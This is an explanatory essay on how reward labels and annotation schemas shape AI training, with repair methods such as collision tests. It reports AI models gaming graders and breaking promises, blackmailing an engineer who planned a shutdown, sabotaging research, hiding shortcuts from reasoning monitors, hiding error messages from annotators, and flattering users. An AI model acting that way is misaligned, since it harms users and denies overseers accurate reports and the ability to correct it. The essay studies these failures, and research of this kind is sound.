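In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles but pursued the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

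The reward in this experiment was correctly defined as being for collecting the coin. But reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so the labels favoured neither goal, and the network learned whichever was easier. A model can therefore fail to learn an attribute that the schema includes if the examples never separate it from something else. Moving the coin in some training levels would separate the two goals without adding a category to the schema.

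Doing whatever the grader rewards is another objective that fits the labels in almost any training environment. A grader is the program or model that scores the outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a model was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

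As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is

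gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

A model that follows the grader uses the style more in the first copy, while a model that follows users uses it more in the second. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a model might have adopted its style because it assumed users liked it too, but giving the grader and users opposite preferences rules this out.

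The researchers checked the measure on models they had trained to please one party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. But on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones. It changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the growth is unlikely to come only from later versions absorbing the documents better. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

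The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives results for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version swapped what each one favored.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
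|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had been tested only with a grader that rewarded honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable answers, and did not find the effect. The two models and training runs differ in many ways, so this does not show that the o3 result was wrong, but it means the evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes mainly from one run.

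*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect differences between training runs. Its mathematical framework for how traits spread predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose a run divides 100,000 attempts evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader rewards may be useful in all 100,000 attempts in either case.

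An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can dominate after training, even when it starts out very rare, if the environments are varied enough. Neither result shows how varied real training environments would have to be.

### Training that carries over to new situations

Anthropic found in 2025 that language models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use the affair for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of preventing this in Anthropic's Claude models. Their three tests covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

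Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts from dilemmas similar to those in the test, after removing every transcript in which the model took the unethical option. Bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then instructed the model to think carefully about its values while answering the same kind of dilemma, and deleted that instruction before training on the new answers. These answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong.

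| Training data | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Bad behaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good choices in test-like dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good choices in test-like dilemmas, with better reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The filter checked only whether the model had taken the unethical option, and every transcript in both of the smaller sets of dilemmas passed. A schema with that one category could not distinguish the two sets, but training on one reduced bad behaviour to 15% and training on the other reduced it to 3%. The difference came from the transcripts themselves, because a model that learns by imitating examples learns from all of their text, including qualities that the label omits.

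The advice data had an even larger effect for its size, matching the largest set of test-like dilemmas with one twenty-eighth of the text. In these conversations a user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma, and the model only discusses it, without using tools. The quality of the answers also mattered. The researchers had the model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, bad behaviour was 19%.

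Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test raised test scores but did not improve results on separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did better on both. Anthropic had used test-like dilemmas to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

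These results come from one company's models and its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the methods work, and do not expect the methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards. Lindsey (2026), who studies Claude's inner workings at Anthropic, is less optimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' first attempts also had narrow effects. They found better data by trying many variants and checking each on tests unlike the training, which a developer could not have done from the labels alone.

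They also found that adding variety to ordinary chat exercises, by including descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request, sped up improvement on the dilemmas. This is compatible with the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking, because varied training favours any strategy that works across environments, and both acting on principle and pleasing the grader can do so. If the labels reward the two equally, variety does not determine which one the model learns.

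### Traits in unrelated data

Models can also acquire traits from data that appear unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

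More worryingly, when the numbers came from a model that gave harmful answers, the copy also began to give some harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect generally required the two models to have the same starting point. Cloud and colleagues proved why in a simplified case. If two networks start with the same internal numbers and one then changes slightly, a small step of training the second to imitate the first's outputs moves it in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about. The lists contain a trace of the first model's internal changes, and only a closely related model responds to it.

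Adding categories would not help an annotator here. Someone who reads "285, 574, 384" can record whether the list is in the right format, but has no basis for labeling it as the output of a model that favors owls. A developer could, however, label which model the data came from, and avoid training a model on the output of a badly behaved one built from the same base model.

### Penalties on what a model writes

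When a schema does name a bad behaviour, the label may depend on the model's own description of it. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts less often, and a larger share of the ones it took went unmentioned.

A label that records "the reasoning mentions a shortcut" gives the same value to a model that takes no shortcuts and to one that takes them without mentioning them. Training can lower the penalty by teaching a model to stop taking shortcuts or to stop mentioning them. The second may be easier, just as hospitals found it easier to change their codes than the way they treated patients. The written reasoning may also cover less of what newer models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude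 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Influence without control

The claim that annotation schemas limit a system's objectives holds only in a weaker form. Omitting an attribute from the schema removes direct control over it, but training can still influence it through a correlation with the reward, the way the network generalises, or details of the examples that no label records.

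Suppose training in the returns example continues until every return goes through, with kind and abrupt returns still growing by the same factor. Kindness rises from 40% to 60%, which was its share among completed returns at the start. It then stays there, because every attempt earns the same reward. A shop that wanted its agents to be kind 90% of the time could not ask for this through the database check. If abrupt agents had completed more returns at the start, the same check would have made the agents less kind.

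The shop could still train its agents on examples of kind conversations, as Kutasov and colleagues did with ethical advice. But if it then used only the database check, it would not know whether the examples had worked, or whether later training had undone their effect.

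## Finding and repairing what a schema leaves out

Developers can test for a quality before release even if they never reward it in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy, the tendency to please users even when this is bad for them. The new version proved sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

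### What OpenAI measured before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update it added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not report any training runs with one signal removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

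OpenAI's new model version did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, discourages sycophancy, but no launch test measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released it.

The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data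 risky.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trials look good. That policy would have stopped the April release, but it will sometimes hold back a good model, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often testers' doubts are right.

### Counting the differences a schema cannot record

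A designer can look for gaps before collecting any labels. The proof that no objective can separate behaviours with identical labels suggests a simple check, which one could call a collision test. It is not an established method and has no record of results.

The designer lists qualities that matter and, for each one, writes two outputs that differ in that quality and as little else as possible. Annotators or a program then label every output under the schema, without being told which outputs are paired. If both outputs in a pair get the same labels, the pair collides. The table shows this test applied to the database check that scored Mei Davis's conversation with the shop's agent.

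| Pair | First conversation | Second conversation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns the bottle | Changes nothing | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | Gives both sums | Gives only one | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | Returns the bottle | Returns the pet bed by mistake | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | Asks before issuing the refund | Issues it without asking | 1 and 1 |
| 5 | Is kind | Is abrupt | 1 and 1 |
| 6 | Explains the shop's rule correctly | Invents a reason | 1 and 1 |
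| 7 | Takes 6 messages | Takes 30 messages | 1 and 1 |
| 8 | Mentions only Davis's details | Reads out another customer's address | 1 and 1 |
| 9 | Matches each sum to the right option | Swaps the two sums | 1 and 1 |
| 10 | Fails to return the bottle and admits it | Fails and claims success | 0 and 0 |

Seven of the ten pairs collide. Adding the question "Was everything the agent told the customer true?" would separate pairs 6, 9 and 10. A question about confirmation would separate pair 4, leaving three collisions. A designer can test candidate questions this way to find the few that separate the most colliding pairs, and may decide that some differences, such as the number of messages, do not need a label.

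The share of collisions depends on the designer's list, and the test cannot find a quality that is not on it. Human annotators' labels also vary by chance, so the designer can have some outputs labelled twice and count a pair as separated only if its labels differ more often than those of the duplicates. The direction of the difference matters too, because annotators who prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious truth separate the pair but rank it in the wrong order.

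### Finding criteria in the data

Several methods search existing data for qualities that nobody listed. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a small number of features. For each pair of replies, they turned both texts into lists of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. The autoencoder learned 32 features from these differences, and about four features are active for a typical pair. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature in a phrase such as "uses emojis". Another model checked the description on new pairs.

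This stage uses no preference labels, so developers can run it before they pay annotators. It shows which preferences a dataset can measure. If the two replies in every pair are equally kind, annotators' choices cannot reveal whether they value kindness. The analysis is like a collision test, but it examines the replies instead of the labels.

Movva and colleagues then related the features to annotators' choices, adjusting for length. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered a reply's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, often because users preferred an unsafe answer. The researchers swapped winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. The swap raised accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, from 8.9% to 46.2%, without a significant loss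 on other skills.

The repair required no new annotation, but someone had to decide that the users were wrong, and the features alone are not enough to decide such questions. In another dataset, Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues think the annotators objected because sustainability had little to do with the prompts. A reward model trained on these choices might penalise that emphasis even where it was relevant.

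Of the reasons that some annotators wrote down, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features still miss part of what drives people's choices, which they predicted with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model that read the full text. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because the lists of numbers probably do not encode whether an answer is right. The method is therefore a poor way to discover that a schema neglects factual accuracy.

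*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that relies on a language model throughout. The model proposes principles that could explain people's choices, a program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group, and a test filters out those that do not help. The resulting list is scored by the percentage of the original choices that a language model reproduces when it follows the principles. A list that scores well will also reproduce the annotators' mistakes. Movva and colleagues found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as this method did, including LMArena voters' preference against refusals, which *Inverse Constitutional AI* missed.

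People can also correct what a model infers about them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) used a language model to write reasons for choosing each of two options and condense them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. It tested the dimensions on 450 people who each judged 20 dilemmas and 449 who each made 20 film choices. For participants who only made choices, a preference model restricted to the ten dimensions predicted choices more accurately than one restricted to ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

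Other participants could edit what the model had inferred from each choice. Keeping or deleting its inferences improved predictions by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve them for films. Adjusting the inferences on a five-level scale added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. People preferred the film profiles that used their edits even when the edits had not improved the predictions, so an annotator's approval of a list of criteria is weak evidence that the list is accurate. Language-model replies were harder to describe, with fifteen dimensions capturing 6% of the variation among them, compared with 15–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the reply dimensions on people.

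*Annotrace* proposes labels for the runs of AI agents after a language model has read ten randomly chosen runs. It suggests up to three questions with up to four answers each, which the user can edit. A proposal takes about four seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. However, there is little evidence that the labels are reliable. Two language models labelled the same six runs and agreed on 91% of 22 answers, and one more disagreement would have lowered this to 86%. No people took part in this comparison, and agreement would not show that the questions cover what matters. The proposal can also miss rare faults, because a fault that occurs in one run in a hundred has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of ten.

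### Showing annotators more of what happened

Even a good question fails if annotators cannot see what they need to answer it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of an agent's behaviour. In one example, an agent installs software and the annotator reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages, so if the log does not mention a program, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried and hidden the failure.

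Suppose the installation works half the time. The annotator values a success at 6, no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −4 and a hidden one at −5. On average, an agent that reports errors is worth (6 − 4)/2, or 1, and one that hides them is worth (6 − 5)/2, or 0.5. But if the annotator thinks there is only a 20% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure rather than no attempt, that log seems worth 0.2 × (−5), or −1. The agent that hides errors then seems worth (6 − 1)/2, or 2.5, and training favours it. Training favours the agent that reports errors only if the annotator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

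Lang and colleagues proved a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same log. If the agent that looks best to annotators is not the best, it must have at least one of two faults. Annotators may overrate it more than they would overrate the best agent, as in the example. Or it may sacrifice real quality to avoid being underrated, for instance by filling the log with unwanted detail to show that it did the work.

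One possible repair is to build the annotator's beliefs into the reward model. In four small simulations, ordinary training always led to the wrong action, while training that accounted for those beliefs led to the right one three times, once by luck. In practice, developers would have to know what each annotator believes, and even then the feedback may not contain enough information.

A more direct repair is to show annotators what happened next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on comparisons of conversations. The annotator compared the conversations immediately in one version, and in the other only after learning how the customer's decision had turned out. A language model played the customer and the annotator and simulated the outcomes. The researchers then had 200 people use the trained assistants.

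| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked both assistants about equally at first, and a thumbs-up button records roughly that first reaction. The assistant trained on immediate feedback could falsely claim that a product met the customer's requirements. Annotators answered the same question for both versions, which conversation was better, so the improvement came from what they knew when they answered.

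This method depends on a credible simulation of the outcome. It is easy to check whether a television has the resolution a customer asked for, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of events will need a more adaptable simulation.

### Whose preferences the labels record

A schema written with one group in mind can omit what another group cares about. Recruiting a wider range of annotators helps only if their labels can express how they differ. PRISM and Community Alignment are two preference datasets whose creators asked annotators to start conversations about their values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's replies, which came from 21 language models, differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss the subject. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four replies meant to reflect diverse values, and these replies differed more in content.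 PRISM's annotators therefore had fewer chances to choose between values, however much their own values differed.

Recording who gave each label shows disagreements that averaging would hide. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. When they learned this one preference separately for each person from up to 16 of that person's conversations, AUROC for predicting the person's other choices rose by about 0.01. The gain is small, but developers can limit this personalization to harmless matters like formatting, without tailoring political content to each user.

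Annotators can also write the criteria themselves. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026), a project at OpenAI, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Participants ranked replies to contested questions, rated ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. The resulting criteria often conflicted. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

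No reply can satisfy two conflicting criteria, so whoever turns the criteria into a reward has to choose between them. Hitzig and colleagues published all the usable criteria and a short version with up to four compatible, highly rated ones per question. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

### Keeping records that people can relabel

The old labels are usually not enough to update a proxy when circumstances change, because they group different behaviours together. The original text or recording often preserves the differences.

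A homelessness charity had about 40,000 notes that its workers had written after meeting clients. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) devised a schema for labelling progress towards a housing application and applied it to these notes. Labelling with a language model was cheap, but the model missed progress. Experts put 4.6% of the 2019 notes in the highest category, "milestones", and the model's share was 3.6 percentage points lower. Training the model on expert labels removed the difference.

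Chae and colleagues also developed a method for choosing which notes experts should label. The experts first label a small batch. A program uses those labels to estimate where more expert labels would most improve the precision of the final result, and gives those notes a higher chance of selection. A model labels the rest, and the calculation uses the expert labels to correct the model's errors. For the same precision, the method needed 26–31% fewer expert labels than random selection when estimating how more outreach would affect housing, and 37–48% fewer on votes from LMArena. The method chooses labels for one estimate, so a developer training a reward model might need different ones.

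Relabelling old test questions can also reveal why a score changed. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) labelled the questions in 16 language model tests by background, task, operations and form of answer. One model's score on a reasoning test had fallen by almost half after further training. Sorting its failures by the required form of answer showed that it often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Because of a bug in the training code, the model no longer learned when to stop. Fixing the bug, with the same training data, raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, which was higher than before the further training.

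Designers also need to record with each label the schema version that produced it. When a user renames a label in *Annotrace*, for example, the program keeps the old answers and marks them. Without version information, a model trained on records from before and after clinicians got a code for long COVID could learn that the illness first appeared with the code. Labelling a few hundred items under both the old and new versions would show how much of a change in the totals comes from the new schema.

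Reviewing the residual category can show how to revise a schema. Suppose the share of posts that a platform labels "other" rises from 1% to 2%. The count doesn't explain the rise, so a moderator reads 100 of the posts and finds that 40 publish a private person's movements, like the post about the nurse. That would justify a new category. If the posts had nothing in common, the share might have risen only because annotators were working faster. A classifier that takes the policy as input may need only one new sentence in the policy to cover the category, but the platform can find earlier cases only if it kept the posts.

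Raw records are expensive to keep safely because they contain names, addresses and illnesses. Outsiders cannot relabel decisions when privacy rules exclude these details, as they do in the European Union's moderation database.

### The case against longer schemas

All these methods tend to add labels, which can mean more work. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, calls producing rubrics that are both reliable and scalable a key challenge. But extra questions about the same text can take little extra time, as the annotation times for highlighted passages showed.

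Longer lists may also bring little benefit. In Hitzig and colleagues' project, the full lists averaged 15.4 criteria per question and the short ones about four. In a test with 140 questions and 982 people, scores from the full lists put pairs of replies in the same order as the crowd 75% of the time, compared with 76% for the short lists. The test was narrow, since the replies to each question were one popular answer and two rewrites of it. It also measured agreement with the crowd as a whole, not how much the missing criteria matter to a minority.

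Two annotators are less likely to fill in a long form identically than a short one. If they agree on each of ten independent questions 90% of the time, they will agree on the entire form only about 35% of the time. But each answer is as reliable as it would be on a shorter form, so designers should measure agreement question by question. Vague wording is often a bigger problem than length, as the hate-speech experiment suggested.

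The risk of gaming is harder to dismiss, because each label added to the reward is another one the model can learn to game. The thumbs-up signal probably made GPT-4o's objective worse, and the medical rubrics may have done similar harm.

Developers can reduce this risk by recording a label without rewarding it, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's yes/no marks. A launch test for sycophancy can work the same way. Training does not directly optimize for such a label, so a good score on it is more informative. The protection weakens if developers keep retraining until a version passes. Suppose a test wrongly passes a sycophantic model 10% of the time. If a company submits ten sycophantic versions and the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass.
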